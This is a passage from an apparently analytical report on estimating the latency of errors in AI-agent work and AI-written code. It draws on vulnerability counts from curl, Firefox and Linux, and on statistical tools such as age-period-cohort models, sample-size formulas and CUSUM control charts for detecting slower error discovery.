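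Vulnerabilities in AI-written code show how large the missing part of a count can be. The Systems Software & Security Lab at the Georgia Institute of Technology tracks them in its Vibe Security Radar project. According to the lab's *About Vibe Security Radar*, the software starts from public security advisories and looks for the commit that fixed each flaw. It then traces the faulty lines back to the commit that introduced them and checks that commit for the signature of an AI tool. Finally, a language model judges whether the commit caused the flaw.

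The project counted 6 such vulnerabilities disclosed in January 2026, 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. The project's data end on 24 March, and at the same daily rate the full month would have had about 45. This adjustment is a crude nowcast, and it still covers only vulnerabilities with a visible signature.

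Hanqing Zhao, who founded the project, estimates that the true number of cases is five to ten times the number detected. His team had confirmed 74, so he puts the real figure at roughly 400 to 700 in open-source software. The team misses cases because some tools, such as GitHub Copilot's inline suggestions, leave no trace, and some developers remove the signatures. Zhao cites OpenClaw, a project that relies heavily on AI-written code and has more than 300 security advisories. The team could confirm AI involvement in only about 20 of them. The estimate seems to rest on projects like this one, not on a random sample of advisories, so the multiplier is very uncertain. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Zhao also warns against treating the roughly 50,000 other cases as human-written.

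Missing fixes are a separate problem. Of the 46,831 advisories on Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, only 24 per cent had a fix that the software could trace. Some of the others may get a public fix later, and any AI-written flaws among them would then enter the series late. Flaws in closed-source programs may never get a public fix. The published total does not separate these two groups, which an analyst would have to do to nowcast the series.

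If q stayed constant, the nowcast would at least show the correct trend, but q can change quickly. Cursor, one of the tools the project tracks, rarely signed its commits before February 2026, so flaws in its newer code are much easier to attribute to AI. The count could therefore rise even if the number of flaws did not.

Researchers could estimate q by taking a random sample of advisories without a signature and investigating who or what wrote the faulty code. Zhao's team is working on models that recognise AI-written code by its style, which would make this easier. Researchers would need to check the models' accuracy on code of known origin.

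The project has also published no counts beyond the January to March series. The dashboard showed 78 cases in total through 24 March, and Panorama's *Vibe Coding*, written after 13 July, still gives the same total and end date. A nowcast that treated the later months as zeros would wrongly show AI-written vulnerabilities disappearing.

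## What happens to latency figures when the search for errors changes

Late recording distorts recent counts for a few weeks or months, but a change in how people search for errors can distort latency figures for years, often in a misleading direction. For example, if a new tool starts to find very old errors, the average latency of found errors goes up even though detection has improved.

### Better detection, longer latency

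Suppose a company's agents make 100 errors every month. Reviewers find 90 of them after two months, and nobody can find the other 10. After five years, the found errors still have an average latency of two months, but 600 errors remain hidden, and their average age is 30 months.

The company then buys a tool that can find the hard errors, and its staff have time to confirm 100 of them a month. In the first month, the average latency of the errors they find is

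(90 × 2 + 100 × 30) / 190 = 16.7 months.

The table shows what happens next if the tool finds hard errors of all ages at random.

| | Errors found per month | Average latency of those errors, months | Hard errors still hidden at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 90 | 2.0 | 600 |
| Months 1 to 6 | 190 | 16 to 17 | 50 |
| Month 7 | 150 | 11 | 0 |
| From month 8 | 100 | 1.9 | 0 |

By month 8 the average latency is almost back to its original value, even though a tenth of all errors used to stay hidden indefinitely and people now find every error within about two months.

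An average moves more slowly if it covers all errors found since the company started. This average rises from 2.0 months to 4.8 by month 7, then takes another two years to fall below 4. Correcting for truncation would not solve the problem, because the distribution of latencies now differs between cohorts.

The average can also fall because detection has got worse. Suppose another company's reviewers find 90 easy errors that are two months old and 10 hard ones that are 30 months old every month, for an average of 4.8 months. If they stop looking for hard errors, the average drops to 2.0 months. The company then seems to find errors more than twice as fast, but the number of undetected errors grows by 10 every month.

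A falling average is hard to interpret. Curl, a program for transferring data over the internet, has unusually good records of its security flaws. *More views on curl vulnerabilities* (2025) shows that for several years the median age of these flaws when reported was around seven years, and that it then fell to about six. People may have begun to find flaws sooner, or they may have found fewer of the old ones. According to the post, it is too early to tell whether the fall will last.

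### Old bugs in the records for 2026

AI tools became much better at finding software flaws in 2026, and the public records look like the first months of the example. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, analysed more than 300,000 CVE records and found 2.3 times as many new records in 2026 as in 2025. Among bugs of known age, severe ones at least ten years old were reported 6 to 11 times as often.

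The share of records rated critical or high also rose, from 46 per cent in 2025 to 56 per cent between July and October 2026. Together with the overall growth in records, this implies about 2.8 times as many severe records. Reports of old severe bugs therefore grew at least twice as fast as reports of severe bugs in general, as they would if people were working through a backlog.

The comparison is rough, because the ages come only from software with dated releases, such as Windows and the Linux kernel. It also doesn't show how much of the increase is due to AI. Only 2.4 to 2.8 per cent of the 2026 records name an AI system as the finder, though many finders may not mention their tools.

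Curl's maintainer, Stenberg, traces every confirmed vulnerability to the commit that introduced it, as *A twenty-five years old curl bug* (2024) explains. The 161 confirmed by December 2024 had a median of 2,583 days from introduction to fix. In June 2026 a single release fixed a record 18, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. Stenberg (2026) lists 9 more for the next release and 22 for the one planned for 14 October. These three releases account for 49 vulnerabilities, about twice as many as in all of 2016, which was the record year as of mid-2025, partly because of a security audit.

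Vulnerabilities were on average about eight years old when reported as of mid-2025, and still eight as of March 2026, according to Stenberg's social media account, bagder. But this average covers every vulnerability since the project began, so it would change little even if the latest finds were much older or younger.

Curl's record for the oldest flaw has risen from 24.7 years in December 2024 to more than 25. AISLE, whose AI system found the current oldest flaw, argues that the easy bugs in curl are long gone. The company has a commercial interest in that view, and the record is weak evidence for it because the highest possible age rises as the software gets older.

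The average age of the flaws reported in 2026 alone would be more useful. Anyone could calculate it from curl's vulnerability file, which lists the affected versions, the finders and, in some cases, their AI tools. One flaw credited to a finder "with Claude" goes back only to version 7.86.0, from 2022.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports 20 to 30 Firefox security fixes a month throughout 2025 and 423 in April 2026. The previous record was 76, in March, according to The Decoder's *Mozilla's agentic AI pipeline turns Claude Mythos Preview loose*. About 345 of the April fixes came from a system in which AI models look for bugs and write tests to prove them. The other 78 or so were still about three times the usual monthly total in 2025.

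Mozilla published 12 of the bug reports and described one bug as 15 years old and another as 20. It called the selection "somewhat arbitrary", so the sample shows that the system found old bugs but not how common they were. The ages also depend on where Mozilla looked, because it pointed the system at particular files and functions.

The number of vulnerabilities found per Linux kernel release rose from around 500 for version 6.9 to roughly 1,200 for 7.0 and nearly 2,000 for 7.2. Linux Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* stresses that more flaws were found, not that the kernel contains more. A discussion on kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman's account, gregkh, names version 5.15, from 2021, as the release that introduced the most vulnerabilities. That count can understate the flaws introduced in newer releases, because people have had less time to find them.

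An analyst needs counts of fixed bugs by both release of origin and date of fix to see whether the bugs being found are getting older. In 2025, LWN, a Linux news site, published a table that counts the fixes in Linux 6.16 by the earlier release that introduced each bug. Comparing it with the same table for 7.2 would show whether developers now fix more old bugs.

### More reports, but fewer verdicts

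AI also finds bugs differently from most people. Liu, Lyu and colleagues classified 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects in *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026). AI first detected the bug in 23 reports from 2025 and 372 from the first nine months of 2026, while the total number of reports stayed about the same.

In 52 per cent of the AI-discovered reports, the AI found the bug by reviewing source code, and in 14 per cent the bug came up during normal use. Among reports with no known AI involvement, 6 per cent came from source code review and 66 per cent from normal use. People using a program notice only the bugs that cause trouble, while a reviewer can also find bugs in code that hardly anyone runs, where bugs are likely to have survived longest.

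Many of these reports do not yet count as discoveries here, because nobody has confirmed the error. Maintainers had confirmed 26 per cent of the AI-discovered reports and rejected 12 per cent, and the other 62 per cent had no clear verdict. Between 26 and 88 per cent of the reports could therefore be real discoveries. Of the 160 reports that maintainers closed within 90 days, 96 had no verdict, and 71 of those had no comments.

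Reports with any AI involvement seem to be getting more reliable. Among those that got a verdict, the share confirmed rose by about five percentage points per quarter. However, the share without a clear verdict also rose, from 43 per cent in 2024 to 52 per cent in 2026. Part of that rise may be due to censoring, since the researchers read the records on 24 October, when maintainers had had only weeks to judge the September reports.

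Counting reports can be misleading about how much the rate of discovery has changed. Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg in May as saying that security reports to curl were arriving at twice the 2025 rate. Lbath and colleagues put the share confirmed as vulnerabilities at about 5 per cent in 2025, and *Copilot or Culprit?* puts it at around 16 per cent by April 2026. If both changes hold for the same period, the rate of confirmed discoveries rose more than sixfold.

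The number of discoveries also depends on what counts as an error. In a later post, Stenberg describes an AI scan that reported 45 findings in curl. The project judged 36 to be ordinary bugs, about five to be vulnerabilities, and four to be wrong. The scan therefore adds 41 discoveries to a list of bugs but only about five to a list of vulnerabilities.

### Age, date and cohort

To allow for changes in the search, we let the discovery hazard depend on two things. Let h(t, s) be the rate of discovery on date s among errors of age t that nobody has found yet. An error made on date o reaches age u on date o + u, so the chance that it is still hidden at age t is

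S(t | o) = exp(−∫ h(u, o + u) du), with u running from 0 to t.

Suppose the hazard is 0.02 a month for errors of every age until a new tool arrives, and 0.20 a month afterwards. At age 24 months, 62 per cent of the errors made two years before the tool arrived are still hidden, compared with 7 per cent of those made one year before it, even though both cohorts contain the same kinds of error.

The errors themselves may also change, for example when a company switches to a new agent. It is natural to add a cohort effect for this:

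ln h = a(age) + b(date) + c(origin).

But the three effects cannot be fully separated, because date always equals origin plus age. The table gives made-up monthly hazards for three cohorts.

| Errors made in | Hazard in 2023 | Hazard in 2024 | Hazard in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2024 | | 2% | 2% |
| 2025 | | | 4% |

Two explanations fit every number exactly. In the first, the search has not changed, but each year's errors are twice as easy to find as the previous year's. In the second, the search becomes twice as effective every year, while an error becomes half as easy to find with each year of age. More data of the same kind would not show which is right. If the search were no more effective in 2026 than in 2025, the hazard for the 2025 errors would stay at 4 per cent in 2026 under the first explanation and fall to 2 per cent under the second.

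*Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis* (2023) shows that adding any slope to the age and cohort effects and subtracting it from the date effect leaves the fit unchanged. This problem affects only straight-line trends. *Constraints in Random Effects Age-Period-Cohort Models* (2019) notes that researchers have known since at least 1983 that curves and other departures from a straight line can be estimated without constraints. If hazards triple at every age in the month a tool arrives, the data can reveal the jump. A steady improvement over five years would be much harder to identify.

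Estimating the trends requires a further assumption. *Methodological insights in Bayesian Age-Period-Cohort analysis* (2025) describes several:

- **Sum to zero.** The age effects add up to zero, and so do the date effects and the cohort effects. This fixes their levels, but slopes can still move between them.
- **Equality.** Two neighbouring groups have the same effect. If the analyst assumes that the 2023 and 2024 errors were equally easy to find, the table implies a better search. If the hazard is the same in the first and second years of age, it implies easier errors.
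- **The intrinsic estimator.** A general-purpose method picks one of the solutions by a mathematical rule, which uses no knowledge of how people find errors.

The credibility of an equality constraint depends on the reason for it. For example, a company that used the same agent for similar tasks in 2023 and 2024 has good reason to treat those cohorts as equal.

*The Age-Period-Cohort-Interaction Model for Describing and Investigating Inter-Cohort Deviations* (2019) objects that age, period and cohort effects may not be separate. This is a serious concern for errors. Mozilla's scans of existing files can find bugs of any age, but Mozilla also plans to scan changes as they arrive, which would mostly find bugs on the day they are introduced. A single date effect cannot describe both kinds of scan, so it is better to estimate the hazard separately for new and old errors, before and after each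 change in the search.

### Measuring the search

A date effect only stands in for whatever changed on that date. If a company records how much it searches, an analyst can use that instead. Let e(s) be the effort on date s, such as the review hours or the number of scans per thousand items. A simple model is

h(t, s) = h₀(t) × e(s)^β.

Doubling the effort doubles the hazard if β is 1 and raises it by 41 per cent if β is one half. In a Cox regression, effort is a *time-varying covariate*, meaning that its value for an item can change during follow-up. Items reach the same age on different dates, so the regression can compare discoveries at that age under different levels of effort.

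This does not fully solve the problem of age, date and cohort. If effort grows by the same percentage every month, its logarithm is a straight line, and the analyst still cannot distinguish more searching from errors that are easier to find. Sudden increases and pauses are more informative, provided they affect the search and not just when errors are recorded. Curl accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, but Stenberg expected people to send queued reports in August. The pause therefore delayed reports without necessarily reducing the search.

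An analyst can also measure latency in search effort instead of calendar time. This means counting the hours of searching an error survived, much as an engineer counts a machine's running hours instead of its age.

| | At first | More hours | More hours and a better tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review hours per module per month | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Average latency, months | 12 | 3 | 2 |
| Average review hours before discovery | 120 | 120 | 80 |

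The last row distinguishes a larger search from a better one. In the backlog example, the hard errors were 30 months old on average, but none went undetected through more than seven monthly runs of the new tool.

A measure of search effort has to measure what goes into the search, but many easily obtained figures measure its results. For example, Qu (2026), in a later study of the kernel, found that reviewers who actively hunt for other people's bugs accounted for about 15 per cent of bug fixes in 2010 and about 30 per cent in 2020–24. That suggests more searching, but the share could also have risen because other developers fixed fewer bugs.

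The units of search effort can also change. Mozilla reports that its system gets better at finding bugs whenever it switches to a better model, so one scan in April may be equivalent to several in February. A company can check for this by running each new tool on the same old code with known errors. It can then treat tools that perform differently as separate kinds of effort.

### Comparing work over the same months

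An analyst who has no record of search effort can still compare groups of work that went through the same search. Comparing groups that went through different searches can mislead. Suppose two agents' errors are equally hard to find, but a change in the search raises the discovery hazard from 0.03 to 0.12 a month on 1 April 2026. Within six months, people find 16 per cent of the errors that the old agent made on 1 January 2025 and 51 per cent of those that the new agent makes on 1 April 2026. The new agent's errors therefore look about three times as easy to find.

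Comparing both groups from April to September 2026 removes the difference. In those six months, people also find 51 per cent of the old agent's remaining errors. With real data, the old agent might still look worse, because people may already have found its easier errors. The fairest comparison uses work that both agents did in the same months, so the errors match in age as well as date.

It is riskier to combine one month's discovery rates at every age into a single curve, as demographers do when they calculate life expectancy. Suppose the 100 errors a month in the backlog example come from 1,000 items, each with at most one error. A curve based on the tool's first month would then predict that about 18 per cent of items will have an error found within five years, but the true figure is 10 per cent. The estimate is too high because the tool is clearing five years of hidden errors, a backlog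 that future cohorts will not have.

### When effort follows suspicion

People search hardest where they expect to find errors. Mozilla, for example, chooses files to scan using human judgement and automated signals. An analyst may then attribute discoveries to the extra effort when they are due to the larger number of errors. A similar problem, called informative censoring, arises when a company stops monitoring work that looks safe.

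Suppose half of a company's modules have 10 hidden errors each and the other half have 2. Reviewers suspect this and spend 40 hours a month on each bad module and 10 on each good one. If every hour uncovers 0.1 per cent of a module's hidden errors, they find 0.4 errors a month in a bad module and 0.02 in a good one. Four times the effort seems to produce 20 times the discoveries, which implies a β of about 2.2. An analyst using that value would predict that doubling all the hours would yield 4.5 times as many discoveries, but it would only double them.

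Comparing each module with itself solves the problem in this example. If review hours double in both kinds of module, discoveries double in each, and β comes out as 1. But the comparison fails if reviewers add hours to a module because it has just started to fail. It is safer to rely on changes unrelated to the state of any particular module, such as an audit scheduled a year ahead or the release of a new tool.

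A company can also create such changes by assigning a tenth of its review hours to random modules, and then estimate β from those hours alone. It will probably find fewer errors per hour in these modules. Reviewers should record why they opened each module so that analysts can separate routine searches from those prompted by suspicion.

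## How long before a lengthening of latency can be seen

Suppose a company keeps its search for errors steady but switches to an agent whose mistakes are harder to find. The company cannot see the longer latency at once, because most of the discoveries that would show it have not happened yet. If each agent makes 20 errors a month and the mean latency rises from 12 months to 24, the difference takes about eight months to show in a good record and almost three years in a list of found errors.

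### How many discoveries it takes

In 1983 Schoenfeld published a formula for the number of discoveries needed to tell two equally large groups apart:

d = 4 (z_α/2 + z_β)² / (ln HR)²

HR is the hazard ratio between the groups, and the two z values come from the normal distribution. For a test at 5 per cent significance, which finds a difference one time in twenty when there is none, z_α/2 is 1.96. For 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of the given size, z_β is 0.84.

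With d discoveries split about evenly, the standard error of the estimated ln HR is roughly 2/√d. To be detected four times out of five, the true ln HR must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero. Solving ln HR = 2.80 × 2/√d for d gives the formula.

If latencies are exponential, doubling the mean halves the hazard, and detecting that change takes 4 × 2.80² / (ln 0.5)², or 66, discoveries. Detecting a 50 per cent rise in latency takes 191, and a 25 per cent rise takes 631. More discoveries are also needed for greater power. The trial planned in *Empirical Comparison of Win Ratio and Joint Frailty Models*, with a hazard ratio of about 0.85, needs 1,156 events for 80 per cent power and 1,548 for 90 per cent.

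Comparing groups of unequal size takes more discoveries. If a share p of the subjects is in one group, 1/(p(1 − p)) replaces the 4, according to CBU statistics Wiki's *Survival analysis sample size calculations*. *Sodium channel-inhibiting drugs and cancer survival*, the protocol for a study of cancer patients, has 20 patients who did not take the drugs for every one who did. It therefore needs 1,344 deaths to detect a hazard ratio of 1.42, while equal groups would need about 255. The protocol also repeats Schoenfeld's warning that the calculation may be unreliable when the groups are not randomised and differ greatly, as they do when a company gives its new agent the hardest tasks.

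### From discoveries to months

Oncostat's *Sample Size computation methods for survival endpoints* explains that the number of events needed does not depend on how quickly subjects join or how long follow-up lasts. These two factors determine how long it takes to collect the events.

The easiest case is a known set of errors, such as issues that a tool has flagged or mistakes that someone has planted, whose discovery by ordinary reviewers the company then tracks. If a errors are made each month and latency is exponential with mean μ, the expected number of discoveries by month t is

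N(t) = a (t − μ(1 − e^(−t/μ))).

Gomon, Nelissen and colleagues (2022), in *CGR-CUSUM*, derive the same expression for patients who arrive at a hospital at a steady rate. By month 8, each agent has made 160 errors. The mean latency is 12 months for the old agent's errors and 24 months for the new agent's, so people have found about 43 of the old agent's errors and 24 of the new agent's. The total of 67 is just over the 66 required.

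The last column of the table assumes that each agent starts at 20 errors a month and that the number doubles every four months.

| Rise in mean latency from 12 months | Discoveries needed | Wait if volume is steady | Wait if volume doubles every four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66 | 8 months | 6 months |
| 50% | 191 | 14 months | 9 months |
| 25% | 631 | 27 months | 14 months |

Growth in volume shortens the wait, but by less than one would expect from the extra volume. Detecting a 25 per cent rise in latency takes about 1,100 errors from the two agents if volume is steady and 2,400 if it grows, because most errors in a growing record are too recent for people to have found them. The function documented in *Time-to-event sample size calculation (Lachin-Foulkes)* can do such calculations for steady or exponential entry.

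These waits are short by medical standards. A trial of surgery for pancreatic cancer, *Conventional partial pancreatoduodenectomy versus an extended pancreatoduodenectomy (triangle operation)*, is designed to detect a rise in median disease-free survival from 14 months to 21, also an increase of 50 per cent. Its planners need 192 events, and allow 30 months to recruit 270 patients and at least 36 more months to follow them.

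### When only found errors are on record

A list of found errors contains far less information per error. The usual measure is *Fisher information*. Adding it up over all the errors and taking one over the square root gives the approximate standard error of an estimate. An error that people follow until its discovery contributes 1 unit of information about the logarithm of the mean latency. If the list can include an error only when its latency is below a window c, the contribution is

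1 − u² e^(−u) / (1 − e^(−u))², with u = c/μ.

| Window, with a true mean of 24 months | Information per listed error | Listed errors worth one error followed to discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.005 | 190 |
| 12 months | 0.021 | 49 |
| 24 months | 0.079 | 13 |
| 48 months | 0.276 | 4 |

Errors found within a short window were all found quickly, whatever the true latency. With a six-month window, the listed errors take 2.75 months to find on average if the true mean is 12 months, and 2.88 months if it is 24. A one-year difference in the true mean therefore produces a difference of only four days in the observed mean. Individual latencies on the list still vary from zero to six months, so an analyst would need about 3,000 listed errors from each agent to detect that difference reliably.

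Waiting helps because it lengthens the window for older errors. With 20 errors a month from each agent, a doubling of latency could be seen in a list after about 33 months, when the list had around 730 errors. If the number of errors doubled every four months, the wait would be about 23 months and the list would need about 3,300 errors. Both estimates use a large-sample approximation and assume that latencies are exactly exponential, so the real wait would probably be longer.

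The number of errors on the list changes much sooner. If the new agent's errors take twice as long to find, only about half as many are found in the first months as were found for the old agent. But the list alone, like the insurers' reporting triangle, cannot show whether errors are being found more slowly or there are fewer of them.

### A running total of missing discoveries

The calculations so far assume one comparison at a planned date. A company that does not know when latency might change needs to keep monitoring it. Engineers and hospitals do this kind of monitoring with *control charts*, which plot a running statistic and raise an alarm when it crosses a *control limit*. The time until an alarm is the *run length*, which should be long if nothing has changed and short if something has.

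The best-known type is the *CUSUM*, or cumulative sum, which Page introduced in 1954. Biswas and Kalbfleisch adapted it to survival times in 2008. Their chart looks for a rise in deaths, but reversing the signs makes it look for a fall in the hazard, which is what slower discovery means. Let E be the number of discoveries expected at the normal hazard, N the number that occurred, and ρ the hazard ratio the company wants to detect. The statistic is the largest value, over all possible starting dates up to now, of

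(1 − ρ) E − ln(1/ρ) N,

with both counts running from the starting date. In practice the chart adds up these terms as time passes and restarts from zero whenever the sum becomes negative. If ρ is one half, every expected discovery raises it by 0.50 and every actual one lowers it by 0.69.

| Month | Discoveries expected | Discoveries made | Change | Chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11 | −2.6 | 0 |
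| 2 | 10 | 9 | −1.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 6 | +0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | +2.2 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | +1.5 | 4.6 |

With a control limit of 4, the alarm comes in month 5. Without the restart from zero, a long period of quick discovery would push the running total below zero and delay the alarm.

To calculate E, an analyst adds up the normal hazard over everything still under follow-up, so E rises with the amount of work. The calculation needs a record with a row for every item or every known error, and the normal hazard has to be right. If a company took the hazard from a fast-growing list of found errors, where a true mean latency of 12 months can look like 3.9, it would expect three times as many discoveries as normally occur, and the chart would raise an alarm even though nothing had changed.

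### False alarms against delay

Raising the control limit reduces false alarms but delays real ones. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (Gomon, Fiocco and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to choose the limit. The analyst can fix the average time between false alarms, for example at five years, or the chance of any false alarm within a period. Either way, the analyst usually simulates many histories in which nothing changes and picks the limit that gives the chosen value.

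Raising the limit is a favourable trade between false alarms and delay. Steiner and Jones (2009), in *Risk-adjusted survival time monitoring with an updating exponentially weighted moving average*, found for their own chart that the logarithm of the time to a false alarm rises roughly linearly with the limit, so each step up in the limit multiplies that time. For a CUSUM, each step adds only a fixed number of discoveries to the delay. Steiner and Jones also warn that people learn to ignore a chart with very frequent false alarms.

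The right limit also depends on volume. To keep the chance of a false alarm at about 10 per cent over six years, Gomon, Nelissen and their co-authors needed a limit of 3.15 for hospitals with 0.2 patients a day and 5.41 for those with 1.7. If a company's work kept doubling and it never revised its limit, it would get more and more false alarms.

The time until a real alarm depends on which errors have become harder to find. Suppose the control limit is 5 and agents make 20 errors a month with a mean latency of 12 months, so that 240 are hidden at any time and people find 20 a month. The mean latency then doubles.

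| What has slowed down | What the chart covers | Typical time to an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery of all errors, because reviewers do less | All errors | Under 2 months |
| Discovery of new errors only, because the agent has changed | Errors made since the change | 6½ months |
| Discovery of new errors only, because the agent has changed | All errors | 14 to 15 months |

In the last row, people still find the old agent's errors at the normal rate, which pulls the chart back towards zero. Tran, Kvaløy and Kørner (2024), in *Monitoring time to event in registry data using CUSUMs*, also expect a longer delay when a change affects only new arrivals, as when a hospital introduces a new operation. A company that knows when it switched agents can start a separate chart on that date.

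Tran and colleagues designed their chart for cancer registries that record deaths without reliable causes. They split the hazard into the part the whole population faces and the excess due to cancer, and monitor only the excess. The same approach could suit code, where a faulty line may be removed without anyone noticing the fault. If sound lines disappear at 3 per cent a month and faulty ones at 8 per cent, the excess of 5 percentage points could serve as the discovery rate, provided that faulty lines are otherwise as likely to disappear as sound ones. Halving that excess lowers the total hazard only from 8 to 5.5 per cent, so detecting the change in a comparison of two groups would take about 224 disappearances instead of 66 discoveries.

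### Charts that estimate the change

The Biswas–Kalbfleisch chart works best if the analyst guesses the size of the change correctly. The CGR-CUSUM doesn't need this guess because it estimates both the hazard ratio and the item at which the change began. For every possible starting item, it estimates the hazard ratio as N/E from that item onwards and calculates the statistic with this estimate as ρ. It then keeps the highest value across all starting items. If a company expected 30 discoveries among its latest items and made 18, the estimate is 0.6 and the statistic is 0.4 × 30 − 0.51 × 18, or 2.8.

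Gomon and colleagues compared the charts on simulated hospitals with about 2.3 patients a day, where half the patients would normally have a failure within a year. They set the limits so that false alarms came every 15 years on average. The table gives the average number of days until an alarm when the failure rate was too high from the start. The CGR figures come from a simplified version that cannot raise an alarm sooner than the full chart.

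| True hazard ratio | Biswas–Kalbfleisch, set for 1.4 | Biswas–Kalbfleisch, set for 1.8 | CGR-CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 409 | 639 | 480 |
| 1.4 | 205 | 240 | 229 |
| 2.0 | 110 | 101 | 95 |
| 3.0 | 75 | 65 | 52 |

A wrong guess about the size of the change delays detection most when the change is small. For a hazard ratio of 1.2, setting the chart for 1.8 instead of 1.4 adds more than seven months to the delay.

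All these figures are for failures that become more frequent, and a slowdown takes longer to detect. By the paper's approximation, a chart with limit h needs about h / (θ + e^(−θ) − 1) events to detect a change, where θ is the logarithm of the true hazard ratio. At the CGR chart's limit of 7.73, a doubled hazard takes 40 events and 100 days to detect. A halved hazard would take 25 events, but about 150 days, because the events arrive more slowly.

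The paper also applies the charts to hip replacements at 97 Dutch hospitals between 2014 and 2020. The national register had been using a yearly *funnel plot*, which compares hospitals by the share of implants that fail within a year of surgery. Among hospitals that this plot flagged after three years, the Biswas–Kalbfleisch chart typically signalled 15 months earlier and the CGR-CUSUM 17 months earlier. Detection still took about a year and a half, partly because fewer than 2 per cent of implants failed in their first year at a typical hospital. Both charts missed two of the flagged hospitals and flagged others that the plot had not. The charts were faster than the plot, but these data cannot establish whether they were more accurate, because nobody knows which hospitals really had a problem.

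### The updating moving average

Steiner and Jones use a weighted average instead of a cumulative sum. Each patient has a score that changes with time, and the chart at time t is

w s(i, t) + w(1 − w) s(i − 1, t) + w(1 − w)² s(i − 2, t) + …,

where patient i is the latest to have had surgery and w is a small weight, such as 0.01. One possible score is 1 if the patient has died and 0 otherwise, minus the probability of dying by that time. In terms of errors, an item's score drops a little every day that nobody finds an error in it and jumps when somebody does. Slower discovery therefore lowers the average, and the company needs an alarm at the bottom of the chart, where Steiner and Jones, who were looking for deaths, did not put one.

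Steiner and Jones simulated a heart surgery unit with 2.7 patients a day in which the odds of death within 30 days doubled. They set the charts' limits so that half the time a false alarm would occur within 1,000 days. The median time to a real alarm was 56 days for their best chart, 58 days for the Biswas–Kalbfleisch chart, and 77 days for a chart that waited until each patient's 30 days were over. On seven years of real data from a surgical centre, all three kinds of chart raised an alarm in mid-1995. Steiner and Jones concluded that it was probably false, since no change had lasted.

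Their weights would not suit errors that take a long time to find. When w is 0.01, an item 688 places behind the newest has less than a thousandth of the newest item's weight. At 2.7 operations a day, 688 operations take more than eight months, far longer than the 30 days of follow-up. A company with 1,000 completed items a month would complete 688 in three weeks, so an error found after a year would hardly move the chart. The company would need a much smaller w, or a separate average for each age.

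### Early indicators

Many companies would prefer a simpler figure, such as the share of all items in which someone finds an error within 30 days. Every item in the calculation has had the same 30 days, so growth does not bias the figure, and each month's figure is final a month later.

This measure is also surprisingly slow to reveal a change, because it ignores everything after day 30. The table again uses the known errors, with 20 a month from each agent and mean latencies of 12 and 24 months. The wait includes the time the last errors take to reach the chosen age.

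| Share found within | Mean latency 12 months | Mean latency 24 months | Errors needed from each agent | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 8% | 4% | 577 | 30 months |
| 3 months | 22% | 12% | 202 | 13 months |
| 6 months | 39% | 22% | 109 | 11 months |
| 12 months | 63% | 39% | 65 | 15 months |

The full record, which uses discoveries at every age, needs eight months to show the lengthening. A very short window yields too few discoveries, and a very long one delays the answer. In this example six months is about right, but the best window depends on the true latency, which the company is trying to estimate.

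An early indicator can also miss the change. Suppose half of all errors take two weeks to find on average and the other half take a year. If the slow half starts taking two years, the overall mean rises from about 6 months to 12, but the share found within a month falls only from 47 per cent to 45. If a new test suite catches a few more of the quick errors at the same time, that share will rise.

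*The STRAND Chart* (Grigg, 2018) tracks several shares together. For the heart surgery data, it plots the shares of patients who had died within half a day, 2, 10, 20 and 30 days of their operation. A cluster of unusual deaths three and a half years into the data did not show in the half-day share. It stood out in the two-day share, then faded in the 10-day and 20-day shares as longer survivals balanced it. A chart with only the half-day share sometimes detected simulated changes faster than the full set, but it would have missed this cluster. A company could do the same with the shares of errors found within a day, a week, a month and six months.

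| Indicator | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Average latency of errors found this month | Almost any change, if work is growing fast |
| Share of items with an error found within 30 days | Slower discovery after day 30; a fall may also mean fewer errors |
| Shares at several ages | Changes beyond the last age; more lines also mean more false alarms |
| Discoveries compared with the number expected | Which ages have slowed, and whether there are simply fewer errors |
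| Share of planted errors found within 30 days | Slower discovery of errors unlike the planted ones |

Planted errors are the only ones in the table whose number the company knows for certain, so it can use them to tell slower discovery from better work without waiting for a recheck of old items.

### Batches and repeated looks

Schoenfeld's formula treats each discovery as independent evidence, but people often find errors in batches. If discoveries come in groups of m, and the correlation within a group is c, the number needed rises by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)c. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, it rises from 66 to about 125.

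The increase can be much larger in code. When Gurov allowed for links between lines in the same project, his intervals became at least 2.4 times as wide. Offsetting a 2.4-fold widening takes nearly six times (2.4²) as many discoveries. At 20 errors a month from each agent, the time needed to detect a doubling of latency would rise from 8 months to 22. This also assumes that the extra discoveries come from new projects.

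Batches can also cause false alarms on a control chart. Suppose people normally find 20 errors a month, but a reviewer enters them all on the last day. With ρ at one half, the chart climbs by 10 during the month and then drops back to zero. Any limit below 10 would produce a false alarm every month, so the company should update the chart only after each batch arrives.

Testing the data repeatedly also raises the number of discoveries needed. If an analyst tests at the 5 per cent significance level ten times, at evenly spaced points as discoveries accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19 per cent. To bring that chance back to 5 per cent, the analyst can require a difference of 2.56 standard errors at every test instead of 1.96. Keeping the power at 80 per cent then takes up to 85 discoveries instead of 66, although the analyst may be able to stop early if the difference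 is large.

Testing each month's new data separately is worse, because twelve independent tests have a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. The 2023 paper on control chart software advises against drawing funnel plots repeatedly for this reason. Control charts can be checked continuously because the analyst sets their limits to fix the chance of a false alarm over a whole period, but that chance applies to each chart separately. With a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in six years at each of the 97 Dutch hospitals, about five would be flagged even if all of them were performing normally. A company that runs a separate chart for every agent, team and type of task will have the same problem.
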